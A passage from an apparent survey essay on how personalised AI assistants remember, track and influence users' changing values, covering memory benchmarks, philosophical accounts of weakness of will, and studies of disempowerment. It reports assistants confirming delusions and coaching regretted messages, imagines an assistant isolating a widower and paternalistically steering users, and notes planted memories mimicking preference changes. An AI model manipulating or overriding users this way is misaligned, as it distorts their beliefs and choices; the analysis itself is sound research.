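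*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts with 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots, but for its test of updating, GPT-5.2 wrote the new dialogues and people then checked them. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) uses 2,400 histories, 60% of them synthetic, to test whether models detect a change of opinion that follows new evidence and report no change when there has been none.

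| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| HorizonBench (Li and colleagues) | Choose the reply that fits a current preference | 52.8% correct |
| VitaBench 2.0 (Chen and colleagues) | Carry out a task in a way that suits the user | Average score of 0.503 out of 1 |
| PERMA (Liu and colleagues) | Choose a reply that fits preferences built up over many conversations | 88.2% correct on requests about one topic |
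| AlpsBench (Xiao and colleagues) | Update stored facts after a new conversation | 0.779 out of 1, on a measure that penalises both missed and invented facts |
| BeliefShift (Myakala and colleagues) | Estimate the user's opinions after new evidence | 0.83 out of 1 |

The scores measure different things, so the table doesn't show which benchmarks are harder. The contrast between PERMA and HorizonBench still suggests that models may be better at collecting preferences that accumulate than at noticing that one has replaced another. But other differences could also explain the contrast, since PERMA's histories are much shorter, at about 34,000 tokens, and its questions did not go through HorizonBench's filter.

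VitaBench 2.0 found that agents can know a user's preferences and still fail to act on them. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the user's true preferences, the DeepSeek and Claude models still averaged only 52.7% and 51.2%. Agents often chose highly rated or popular items over ones that suited the user. An assistant could therefore notice every change in Ruth's tastes and still book the wrong restaurant. The overall score combines changed and unchanged preferences, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from missed changes.

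GPT-5.2 scored best on updating in AlpsBench. It had also written the update dialogues, which may have given it an advantage. But Gemini 3 Flash was close behind at 0.769, so the choice of model to write the dialogues probably doesn't explain the general result.

Myakala and colleagues claim that models face a trade-off between following real changes of mind and resisting false ones. With retrieval, GPT-4o scored 0.83 on following real changes and 0.61 on resisting false ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. But across all seven models tested, the two scores tend to rise together, so the evidence for a trade-off comes mostly from these two models, which are now old.

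The score for resisting false changes is also doubtful. It compares the direction of the change a model reports with the direction of the user's actual change, in sessions where the user's preference isn't supposed to change. If the actual change is exactly zero, the formula gives every model a perfect score, so the differences between models may partly reflect small inconsistencies in the human labels.

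### Memory designs and views of the person

A developer has to decide what an assistant stores and what happens to old entries when new information arrives. The assistant can add a new entry, overwrite or summarise old ones, or let them expire, and each choice assumes something about the user. Suppose Alice told her assistant in January to refuse fast food because of her illness. In June, she mentions that her doctor has discharged her but says nothing about food. When the assistant plans her lunches in July, it is unclear whether the January instruction still applies.

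An assistant that only appends keeps both conversations and searches them when needed. It treats Alice as the sum of everything she has told it and never replaces one statement with another. A search about lunch will find the January instruction but may miss the news from the doctor, as the searches in HorizonBench missed the life events. If it does, the assistant follows the old instruction. But because appending preserves both conversations, a better model, or Alice herself, could later see them and correct the mistake.

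Overwriting represents her only by her current preferences. If the assistant concludes that the discharge ended her instruction, it replaces the January entry with one that allows fast food. The record is then up to date, but it no longer shows that she once asked for help, which she might want the assistant to know if she fell ill again. If the conclusion was wrong, the assistant has also erased the evidence against it. Xiao and colleagues classify updates as keeping, adding or modifying an entry. They have no category for simply deleting one, although people often stop caring about something without wanting anything in its place.

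When the assistant summarizes Alice, it presents her character as settled. It might write that she has recovered and is more relaxed about food, although she never described her life that way. On Schechtman's narrative view, whether the instruction still fits would depend on Alice's own understanding of her life, but the summary gives the assistant's account instead.

Summaries can also leave out evidence that would help with a later decision. Li and colleagues told Astra and Argon to write notes of up to 400 words from the relevant conversations and to record any preference that had changed and why. Astra scored 21.5% from its notes and 27.0% from the conversations themselves, and Argon scored 42.0% and 58.0%. In VitaBench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.503 with the full history, 0.454 with a memory that it edited itself, and 0.430 with one that stored records and searched them. Some weaker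 models did better with a memory than with the full history. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 0.140 with the full history and 0.231 with a memory that it edited itself.

A stored fact can also lose the context needed to interpret it. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a middle-aged professional who once played a student in a role-play and now wants help with his CV. An assistant that had stored "student" as a fact about him could put it in the CV. On questions that tested whether a model could tell real details from fictional ones, the model did worse with each of the seven memory systems than without one. It scored 0.224 with the best memory system and 0.260 alone.

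Under an expiry rule, an entry lapses after a set time unless something renews it. This resembles giving an earlier self less authority as psychological connectedness declines, and it has a similar fault. If entries lasted six months, Alice's instruction would lapse in July even if she were still ill, and so would the entry for a peanut allergy she had mentioned the same day.

Keeping only the ten most recent turns, as in HorizonBench, is an extreme version of expiry, and it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about nine points. A more selective version may do better. Liu and colleagues describe MemOS, a memory system that ages out obsolete facts and reinforces relevant ones. In PERMA, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.1% with MemOS and 78.0% when it read the full history. MemOS has many other features, though, so expiry may not explain the gain. The MemOS paper's lead author also co-wrote PERMA.

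A developer could combine these designs. The assistant could keep the January conversation, mark the instruction as possibly out of date when the June news arrives, and record the reason for its doubt. Someone would still have to decide whether to act on the change, but they would have the evidence. In HorizonBench, adding one sentence improved results, which suggests that an explicit record of a change would help if it were correct. But Astra and Argon did worse when instructed to write such records, so Alice is probably the best source for that sentence.

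## Telling a change of mind from a lapse, a mistake or outside pressure

Alice may be the best source on whether she has changed, but she can still be wrong. At noon on Friday she might sincerely say that she no longer cares about eating well, then be annoyed on Saturday that her assistant took her word for it. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser "drops anchor" if it holds a user to the values she started with, and "chases the horizon" if it follows whatever values she professes now. Either policy would sometimes fail her, so Lang wants the adviser to work out, case by case, why a user contradicts its picture of her.

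### The lapsed vegetarian

In an example from Lang, a traveller asks her adviser whether to eat a meat dish her host has offered. According to the adviser's models of who she is and who she hopes to become, she is a lapsed vegetarian who hopes to return to a strict diet, so it reminds her of that hope. She answers that she doesn't recognise herself in the description.

She is telling the adviser that its picture of her is wrong, not asking it to be patient while she improves. If she and the adviser have understood each other, Lang sees three possible explanations. The second column of the table adds invented details to her story.

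| Explanation | What might have happened | Signs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's model is faulty | She gave up meat for a month to save money, and the adviser recorded a moral commitment | She says she *never* held the value | Correct the model |
| Her values have changed | She has come to think that eating well-kept animals is fine | She says she *no longer* holds the value, and it now feels foreign to her | Update the model |
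| Weakness of will or self-ignorance | She still thinks eating meat is wrong, but the dish smells wonderful | She may say either thing, but she feels torn or feels that she is betraying herself | Keep the model and talk to her about it |

If she is honest and knows herself, we can tell the first two explanations apart well enough by whether she says "never" or "no longer". But someone giving in to temptation can say either, and may even mean it.

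Lang's hardest example comes from the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu. A man wants to live as a utilitarian, always doing what produces the most good overall. When his adviser tells him to give away a large part of his income, he replies that utilitarianism demands too much. He may have found a good objection to the theory, or realized that he never fully believed it, and Lang would accept either as a legitimate revision. But he may also have slipped from "I find this too costly to live by" to "this theory is too demanding" because he wanted to keep his money. Lang distrusts that step, since living up to an ideal often feels intolerable just when it requires a sacrifice. The man's reply is the same in each case, but his history may help to tell them apart, because someone who has given generously for two years before objecting knows more about the cost than someone who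 objects to the first donation.

### Two ways of seeing the same meal

Philosophers disagree about what weakness of will is. Socrates denied that anyone knowingly does what is worse, while Donald Davidson thought people do this when they act on weaker reasons against their better judgment. Lang builds on Agnes Callard's version of Davidson's view, which starts by distinguishing two kinds of conflict.

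In an extrinsic conflict, a person has two wants that happen to exclude each other. A visitor with one day in a town can either go hiking or hear a great orchestra, but with a second day she could do both. In an intrinsic conflict, the wants oppose each other directly. When the vegetarian considers the dish from the viewpoint she endorses, its taste is no reason at all to eat it. From her other viewpoint, the taste is all that matters. Lang compares this to the drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit, but not as both at once. The vegetarian can't weigh the two views against each other, because each leaves out what the other counts.

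Callard calls the view a person endorses on reflection her dominant perspective, and the other view her subordinate perspective. A weak-willed person draws on the dominant perspective when she says what matters, but acts on a reason from the subordinate one. So the vegetarian can eat the lamb while sincerely saying that she knows better.

This distinction helps an assistant tell whether a choice could be a lapse. Weakness of will doesn't explain an extrinsic conflict, so when Ruth chooses between an audit and an evening with her children, her assistant doesn't need to look for a lapse. In an intrinsic conflict, Lang thinks the adviser should support the dominant perspective by default, because the user has endorsed it and it often has a long history in her life. But he allows the user to challenge that default, since the subordinate perspective may be the beginning of a value she is still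 learning to hold.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery and lies to the men hunting for runaways. Huck believes he is doing wrong and feels guilty. Philosophers call this inverse akrasia, because he acts against his own judgment and does the better thing.

The signs in Lang's table would lead an assistant to misjudge Huck. He feels that he is betraying his principles, which the table counts as evidence of weakness of will, so an assistant that supported his dominant perspective would encourage him to hand Jim over. Lang says such feelings are only defeasible evidence and cites Huck as the reason for caution, but he doesn't explain how the assistant would recognise that Huck is an exception.

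Readers recognise it because they know that slavery is wrong. Lang's adviser can't use that knowledge, because Lang wants it only to work out what the user's own values imply, not to judge right and wrong itself. He suggests that developers could screen out repugnant values, meaning those well outside what people currently accept as open to debate, but the defence of slavery was well within those limits in Huck's Missouri.

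A developer could give the assistant some fixed moral limits that don't depend on its user or on local opinion. That would help Jim, though it would make the assistant less personal than Lang wants. It would do little for milder cases. For example, a man brought up to despise idleness might feel guilty whenever he plays with his daughter on a workday, and his guilt would look just like the vegetarian's.

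### Inconsistent choices about kidneys

People also contradict themselves when they have neither changed their minds nor given in to temptation. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis. Each session contained 60 choices. Six of the cases came up twice in every session, with the facts and patients reordered so that people wouldn't remember them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

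On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly split.

Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict the choices. They compared people who were steadier than average in both their answers and how they seemed to weigh the facts with people who were less steady in both. Neural networks trained on one person's choices each had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less steady group. For GPT-2, an old language model trained on everybody's choices together, the difference was 5 points. Predictions for the less steady group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

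Part of this gap was unavoidable, because erratic answers are hard to predict whatever their cause. The measure of steadiness also doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Suppose two people see the same case ten times. One chooses patient A eight times and then patient B twice, while the other chooses B only the third and seventh times. They get the same score, although the first may have changed her mind and the second probably wasn't paying attention.

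There is some evidence of real drift in how people choose. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions, agreement between the models tended to be lower the further apart the sessions were. Careless slips alone wouldn't produce that pattern, since they are as likely in sessions a day apart as ten days apart. But the correlation was weak (−0.12), and a change in how people choose isn't always a change in what they value. The steadier participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or perhaps because they were tired. An assistant should follow the simpler way of choosing in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices are the same in both.

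The participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary patients, so the figures don't apply to doctors or to Alice's lunch. In those cases too, though, you can tell from people's choices that they have been inconsistent, but seldom why. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

### Reasoning it out together

Lang also thinks the adviser should ask for reasons, and he calls the resulting conversation co-reasoning. The adviser contributes its memory and its ability to compare behaviour over long periods, while the user contributes what she knows about her own mind and about a life the adviser can't see. Each owes the other an explanation, so an adviser that doubts what she says about herself has to say why.

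Lang sketches three norms for these conversations. A user who held a value last week presumably still holds it unless something has changed. If she says something has changed, she should be able to support that claim. She should offer more support if the change is sudden, large and poorly explained than if it is small and has an obvious cause.

The adviser would first ask the reluctant utilitarian whether he used to believe the theory, and what he thought and felt when it implied that he should donate. It might then ask whether his ideals had seemed too demanding before, whether he had met them anyway, and what was different this time. They might conclude that he now accepts a duty to prevent serious harm only when doing so requires little sacrifice, or that he was never a utilitarian. If neither of them can explain the change, the adviser leaves its models as they are and waits for more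 evidence.

Lang says that this holds users accountable "not by vetoing or coercing them" but by refusing to revise the models without support. That distinction works for an adviser. If the traveller's adviser still thinks she is a vegetarian, she has to put up with a reminder but can then eat the lamb. But if an assistant uses the same model to order her meals, its refusal to revise the model determines what she gets, which amounts to a veto.

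An assistant can avoid this by separating what it does today from what it records about her. It can order the lamb now and keep "vegetarian" in its notes, marked as uncertain. The heavier burden of proof would then apply only to changing the notes, where a short delay does little harm.

### Explaining oneself to an assistant

Even so, it is odd for a person to have to justify a change of mind to something that works for her. In a footnote, Lang says that she has to justify only the claim that her values have changed, not the new values themselves. He admits that people who start by justifying the claim will easily move on to justifying the values. A woman who explains why she stopped going to church will probably end up defending her lack of faith.

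Lang mentions the freedom to rewrite a will, divorce or withdraw consent as a sign that we accept changes in people's values as authentic. But those practices require much less of people than co-reasoning does. A woman who cuts her nephew out of her will has to be of sound mind and free from undue influence, but she doesn't have to persuade her solicitor that she has really stopped loving him. An assistant should have no more authority than the solicitor. It can ask whether she is sure, and she can decline to answer. If she wants an assistant that makes her justify every lapse, she can ask for one.

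Co-reasoning also favours people who are good at giving reasons. Suppose a barrister has promised herself not to drink on weeknights. At nine on a Tuesday, she tells her assistant that the promise reflected a puritanical view of health that she has outgrown. She may only want a glass of wine, but she is fluent enough to meet the burden of proof easily. Her neighbour sang in a choir for thirty years. Since his stroke he struggles to find words, and when his assistant reminds him about rehearsal he says only, "Don't want it." His change is large and sudden, and he can't explain it, so he faces the heaviest burden of proof and fails to meet it.

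Lang leaves for future work any users who have little self-insight or a limited capacity for long discussions. This exception includes the neighbour but not the barrister, whose skill in argument also makes her good at finding excuses. Timing would be fairer evidence for both. If the barrister's objections to the promise appear only after nine in the evening and are gone by breakfast, they are probably excuses. If the neighbour turns down six rehearsals in a row, at different times of day, he probably no longer wants to be in the choir.

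### Power on the other side of the conversation

*Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (Queloz, 2025) criticises Lang's proposal using the liberalism of fear, the political theorist Judith Shklar's view that liberal societies should try to prevent the worst evils before they pursue the greatest good. Lang wants to help people become who they hope to be, but Queloz is more worried that somebody could use such advisers to manipulate people much less powerful than the advisers' owners.

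Queloz argues that personalised advice can also stabilise domination by turning injustices into personal challenges. For example, a nurse on a ward with half the staff it needs might tell her adviser that she no longer cares about being patient with people. Through co-reasoning, they might agree that she still values patience and has been lapsing under stress. The adviser might then suggest breathing exercises, which would do nothing about the staff shortage even if the diagnosis were accurate.

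Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that this depends on the user's aspirations. A nurse who cares about politics could use the adviser to think about staffing and unions. That is true, but the nurse who most needs to hear about them may blame herself, and an adviser that starts from her account of the problem is unlikely to bring them up.

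Lang's answer to the worry about manipulation is that a truly personalised adviser takes in information only from its user. Outsiders could then influence the user only through the theories built into the adviser, such as its account of how values change, and the company could disclose those theories by advertising, say, a "Callardian" adviser. He concedes that it would be hard to verify whether a company had kept to this design. An assistant that books travel and answers letters can't follow the design at all, because it has to read timetables, websites and other people's messages. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) warn in *CAPTURE* that memories planted through such channels can imitate a real change of preference.

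Queloz also doubts that co-reasoning is a conversation between equals. In a passage Lang quotes, he imagines the adviser telling a user that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions" and that her present view is an outlier. The adviser may be wrong, but few people could argue with something that remembers so much. Lang accepts this description but thinks the user should find the adviser hard to resist, just as she should if thirty friends and relatives, or years of her own diary, gave the same evidence.

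Thirty friends can notice different things and correct one another, whereas a single system that misread her once may have misread her 132 times in the same way. The 132 occasions are strong evidence against a user's claim that she *never* cared about something. But if she says that she *no longer* cares, she already agrees that she used to, and we would expect the same record whether or not she changed her mind this morning. It shows at most that she doesn't change easily. A record of her renouncing the same value four times and taking it up again within a week each time would be more relevant, and the assistant would have a good reason to mention it.

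Queloz proposes three political constraints on these advisers. Preventing domination should take priority, the public should be able to contest the norms that the advisers apply, and some civic burdens should be exempt from personalisation. Lang accepts the first two, with reservations about how much democratic control Queloz has in mind. He rejects the third because an adviser that pressed civic duties on an unwilling user would no longer be personalised. A developer could accept that loss of personalisation, since reminding every user to register to vote would make an assistant slightly less personal but no worse.

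### When someone else caused the change

Ruth's husband spent two years lying to her about her aunt. If her assistant asks about the change, she will say that she no longer wants to see her aunt, give clear reasons and feel no conflict. All of Lang's signs point to a real change of values. The burden of proof wouldn't protect her either, because the change was gradual and had an apparent cause. The burden would be greater for someone who had a sudden but genuine religious conversion.

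*Who's in Charge?* (2026) lists signs for a related problem, in which the outside influence is an AI system. It looks for users who accept a moral position with a hesitant "I guess you're right" and later say that the AI talked them into it. It contrasts them with users who push back during the conversation, feel clarity or relief about their new view, and describe it as their own decision. These signs are sensible for researchers reading a finished conversation, but they help an assistant less, because the user's regret may come weeks after the assistant has acted. Also, a person can feel relief either on reaching the right view or on escaping a hard commitment.

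An assistant's questions can influence the answer. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), three language models discussed dilemmas with participants, withheld recommendations and left the decisions to them. The participants' value priorities still shifted, on average, towards a more personal focus, and their favourable ratings of the conversations didn't reveal this. The shift was temporary, and the dilemmas weren't the participants' own. Still, a long discussion with an assistant could cause some of the change it is meant to examine, which is a reason to keep the questioning short.

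### Diagnosing Alice's second request

At noon on Friday, Alice tells her assistant to disregard her instruction about unhealthy food and order her a burger. The assistant can first check whether the conflict is extrinsic. If her team is going to a burger bar to say goodbye to a colleague, the conflict is between her health and her friendships, and she endorses both. If her calendar is empty, it shows no such conflict.

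Suppose also that, of 100 requests like this one, 60 are lapses, 20 reflect a real change of mind, 10 come from a faulty record and 10 from outside pressure. The record might be faulty because the user had meant to rule out only sugary drinks, and the pressure might come from a flatmate who mocks the user's diet. Alice adds that she doesn't care about all that any more. The assistant asks whether it should drop the instruction for good or only for today. The table shows, with invented figures, how many of the 100 requests would remain at each stage.

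| Explanation | All requests | She says she no longer cares | She then answers "for good" | She then answers "only today" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 60 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| Real change | 20 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Faulty record | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside pressure | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 22 | 18 |

Her remark is very weak evidence of whether she changed her mind, because it is consistent with 18 lapses and 16 real changes. Her answer to the question is much more informative. The question also requires only a decision from her, so she can answer it just as well if she is bad at explaining herself.

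If she says "for good", a real change of mind is the most likely explanation, with a probability of 14 in 22, but an assistant that assumed this would be wrong more than a third of the time. The assistant should order the burger and stop refusing such requests, but keep the old instruction on file and ask her once more on Sunday morning, when she isn't hungry. If she mentions that her doctor has discharged her, it can skip the Sunday question. The probability that her flatmate pressured her has risen from 10% to 18%, and the question may not reveal this, because someone he has worn down may sincerely want the instruction gone.

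If she says "only today", the request is probably a lapse, and by her own account the instruction still stands. Whether the assistant should refuse her the burger depends on how much control over her later choices she meant to give it during setup. Either way, the assistant should leave burgers out of next week's lunches.

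## Limiting the assistant's own influence on what the user wants

Alice's assistant, like her flatmate, could have worn her down. Suppose that since January, whenever she complained about salad, it has told her that she is too hard on herself. By June she sincerely wants her old instruction gone, and the assistant has to judge whether this wish is genuine even though it talked her into it.

Forbidding all influence would not be a solution. Explaining Alice's blood test to her may change what she wants to eat, as a good doctor's explanation would. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, so AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that kept the blood test from Alice to avoid influencing her would be preventing a legitimate change.

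The blood test and the soothing both affect what she wants, so both count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, and a designer needs another way to tell them apart.

### Endorsement, consent and openness

A widower talks to his assistant every evening. It agrees whenever he grumbles about his friends, and it often brings up the times they let him down. After a year he has stopped seeing them, and he says the assistant showed him what they were really like.

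This man is grateful for his assistant's influence, but his gratitude is one of its effects, so it can't show that the other effects were acceptable. Treating influence as legitimate whenever the person endorses it later would therefore clear the assistant too easily. A better test would be to tell him how the assistant had talked about his friends, and ask him again after a month without the assistant. This is close to the historical accounts of autonomy, but it might still come too late, because by then his friends have stopped ringing, which seems to confirm what he now thinks of them.

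Requiring an assistant to get consent before influencing what users want would protect them from changes they never agreed to. But people can consent to every step of a change that they would have refused as a whole. Suppose a man agrees in January to let his assistant encourage him to work one extra hour a week. At the end of each month it asks whether to add another hour, and he agrees because the extra work has made him care a little more about his career. By December he is working twelve extra hours a week, which would have appalled him in January. Requiring prior consent is also too strict, because it would rule out acceptable influences that nobody agrees to in advance, such as a borrowed novel changing their view of marriage.

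Another proposal is that influence is legitimate if the person can see how it works. The nudge theorist Cass Sunstein holds that officials who nudge citizens owe them transparency. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that AI makes this duty hard to fulfil. Everyone sees the same warning label on a bottle of lemonade, so people can argue about it together. If an AI system nudges each person differently, people have no shared experience to discuss, and a general notice that the system "may contain nudges" would be of little use, much like a cookie banner.

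Openness can also fail as a test of legitimate influence when the user sees everything. In an example from Koralus, someone in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice if he thought about it for longer. The delivery app displays a large sign showing what is most popular in his area, and he orders that instead because he worries about missing out. The sign is true and he knows what it says, but it has led him to choose for a reason he would reject on reflection. On the other hand, people pick up patience from a patient colleague without noticing, and few would call that influence illegitimate.

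### Influence through questions and reasons

The sign in the delivery app had its effect through anxiety, while the blood test gave Alice a reason. This difference suggests a fourth test, under which influence is legitimate if it works through reasons the person can assess for herself.

Koralus develops an idea of this kind from Socrates. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. Her tutor asks whether she would know it was noon if her watch correctly showed noon but was broken. Most people answer no, and then doubt the definition. Koralus argues that if the student does too, her new view is her own, whether the question came from a tutor, a book or an AI system, because she changed her mind using her own judgment.

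Koralus calls the goal of such questioning erotetic equilibrium, from a Greek word for asking. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would keep it no matter which questions she considered from an appropriate range. She doesn't have to consider them all. For example, someone who has stocked her fridge with care can eat what she finds there, because further thought about nutrition would probably lead her to the same dinner. Koralus wants AI systems to behave like good philosophy tutors, who make sure students face the main questions on a topic but don't try to win them over to a particular answer.

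The assistant's choice of questions can still determine what the user decides. Ruth's assistant could ask her what she would do with a partner's income, who would train the younger accountants if she declined, and how she would feel if a rival took the post. Or it could ask who would put her children to bed, how many weekends she would lose, and why the last partner left. These are all fair questions that Ruth can answer honestly, but the first three might lead her to accept the post and the last three to refuse it, and in either case she would be responding to reasons.

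Koralus can reply that neither decision is in equilibrium until it survives both sets of questions. He thinks that communities of people who seek the truth gradually learn which questions matter, and he would let each user choose the communities whose questions her assistant draws on. That would help Ruth, because experienced partners know what they wish someone had asked them. It would do less for a man who sincerely regards a conspiracy forum as a community of truth-seekers. Someone would have to tell him that it isn't one, and he would question their authority to decide that.

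Koralus also accepts that a tutor's own opinion guides which questions the student explores. He doesn't test whether an AI tutor would leave people's values unchanged. *Deflecting the Value Compass* gives some reason to doubt that it would, since its participants' priorities shifted even though the models gave no recommendations.

The widower's assistant fails three of the four tests. He didn't consent to the influence, he couldn't see how it worked, and the assistant fed him selected grievances. It passes only the test of later endorsement, which is the one a company comes closest to running when it asks users for a thumbs-up.

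### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. For example, if she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an AI assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about wildlife, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

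A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the study mainly measures whether a conversation could lead to one of these three kinds of harm. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

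About 1,140 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

The rates were much higher when people discussed their personal lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, as did about 5% of those on health and on society. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. An assistant that manages someone's family life and diary would spend far more time on the riskier topics, so the low overall rate is a poor guide to how often its conversations would carry this potential for harm.

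The rating scale also fits such an assistant badly. It counts a user as a severe case if she hands over many decisions and actions across different areas of life, but that is what people want a personal assistant for. *Who's in Charge?* itself says that deferring to someone isn't inherently harmful. So a rating of high potential doesn't show whether an assistant serves its user well or has taken over her life.

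Signs of actual harm were less common, appearing for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. The study detected none for value judgments. These figures are probably too low, because the study looked at each conversation separately and many people who regret following advice never go back to say so. In one group of about 50 cases, users had adopted conspiracy theories and other distorted beliefs, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still held those beliefs, as the widower does. In another group of similar size, people had sent partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, and some said "It wasn't me."

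User ratings often don't seem to reflect harm that the user hasn't noticed. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were below average when a user's actions or value judgments had actually gone wrong, but this was to be expected because the study often identified those cases by the user's regret. The result doesn't prove that people liked the disempowering parts, since they chose whether to rate and each rating covered a whole conversation.

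Developers often train on such judgments indirectly, through a preference model that predicts which responses people will prefer. *Who's in Charge?* tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. Selecting the answer the preference model scored highest, from as many as 32, barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model therefore did less harm than the thumbs-up ratings might suggest, but it gave little protection.

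Two of the study's four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation, and one of those two designed and ran all the analysis. They were therefore studying their own company's product and using its models as raters. Researchers elsewhere can at least apply the same method to other chatbots, because the prompts are public.

The study's definition also assumes that people have authentic values that their judgments can match or contradict. That seems right for someone who rereads a message to her sister and doesn't recognise herself in it. It is less clearly right for Ruth, who may not have a settled view yet about whether a partnership is worth giving up her weekends. If talking to her assistant helps her form one, the assistant hasn't distorted an earlier view, because she didn't have one.

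### Steering preferences within limits

Kanwal and Tran think that people normally construct their preferences through dealings with tools, institutions and one another, and that even asking someone what she wants can affect the answer. On this view, an assistant will shape its user's preferences whatever its designers intend. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, treats this as a control problem, in which a system steers something that keeps changing and that it can't observe directly.

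A user's preferences can be divided into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to the person's identity, and abstract values. For a user named Alice, these might be a craving for a burger, a plan to lower her cholesterol, her view of herself as someone who keeps promises, and the value she places on health. Together the layers form a state, θ, that changes from step to step, as do her beliefs and the world around her. The assistant's actions affect all of these, and so does the way its designers have it present options.

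The assistant tries to improve the user's "true experienced well-being", which it can only estimate. Five conditions limit how it may do so. Kanwal and Tran call them meta-preferences, though here the word means constraints on the assistant, whether or not the user has expressed them. For each condition, the last column of the table describes how an assistant could satisfy that condition alone and still harm Alice.

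| Condition | Requirement | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her layers of preference, added up over time, stays below a limit | The assistant ends her conflict about burgers by talking her out of caring about health |
| Reflective endorsement | Judging by her preferences at the end of the period, she has little wish that things had gone differently | The assistant has changed the preferences she judges by |
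| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy | The baseline policy was itself bad for her |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect her preferences are not expected to grow | The assistant tells her only the truths that favour one choice |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the assistant is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | The assistant keeps reopening a choice that she wanted to close |

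One condition can rule out a change that another allows. Talking Alice out of caring about her health would satisfy inner coherence and perhaps reflective endorsement, but bounded influence should forbid it because the change is large. This makes bounded influence the most important of the five conditions for preventing manipulation, but its formula has two faults.

First, the formula compares the user's average preferences under two policies. Suppose opinions range from −1 to 1, and a user would stay at 0 under the baseline policy. If the assistant instead moves her to −1 or 1 with equal probability, her expected opinion is still 0, so the formula gives an influence of zero.

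Second, Kanwal and Tran want to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far preferences are from the baseline at each moment. If the limit is 0.5, an assistant may shift someone's preferences by 0.4 overnight, but it breaks the rule in week 51 if it shifts them by 0.01 a week.

Both faults look fixable. A designer could average the distances instead of measuring the distance between averages, and could limit how much the gap grows from one step to the next. Kanwal and Tran describe their formalism as a starting point and leave open how to measure distance, which baseline to use and how much influence to allow.

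### Whether steering can avoid paternalism

A harder problem is what the assistant steers towards. Kanwal and Tran count "objective dimensions of human flourishing" as part of well-being, along with the satisfaction of preferences. An assistant that estimated that Ruth would flourish as a partner could therefore coax her towards the job a little each week, without being asked, and still meet all five conditions. This would be paternalism, and it could be harder to resist than an open order because she might never notice it.

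Kanwal and Tran say that in cases of addiction, discrimination and violence, it isn't enough to limit an assistant to small departures from non-intervention, and that it may have to intervene to preserve a person's agency. This is persuasive for Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants help resisting his craving. But if someone is content with his drinking, the assistant would be overruling him for his own good, even if its designers described this as preserving his agency.

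They could answer that an assistant will inevitably push its users in some direction, even if nobody chooses one, so explicit limits are better than none. This is a good argument for the five conditions, but it gives only weak support for the target. A designer could keep the conditions as limits and let the user choose the target. If Ruth asked for help becoming more patient with her trainees, the assistant could steer her that way. If she asked for nothing, it would have no goal for her character, though it would still have to avoid changing her by accident.

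Limiting how quickly the assistant can change a user would still involve some paternalism. A smoker who wants to quit this month needs faster change than a cautious default allows. Letting users raise the limit would help him, but the man who added an hour of work every month could then raise it too. If users can't raise it, the developer decides how quickly the assistant may change them.

### When everyone has a fitted assistant

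A limit that looks harmless for one user may matter more when a whole society uses such assistants. Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 users whose values change. They use "alignment strength" to mean how strongly an assistant pulls its user towards its estimate of her values. Their results therefore concern the strength of this influence and don't show that obedient assistants are harmful.

In one run, social conditions changed abruptly at step 30, so that different values suited everyone better. Users with a weak pull of 0.1 fell behind at first but recovered quickly. Those with a pull of 0.5 were still badly adapted when the run ended at step 150. They were also in a trust trap, still using their assistants heavily.

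The effect grows if institutions adapt to what people currently value. The norms that suit a society then change at the speed

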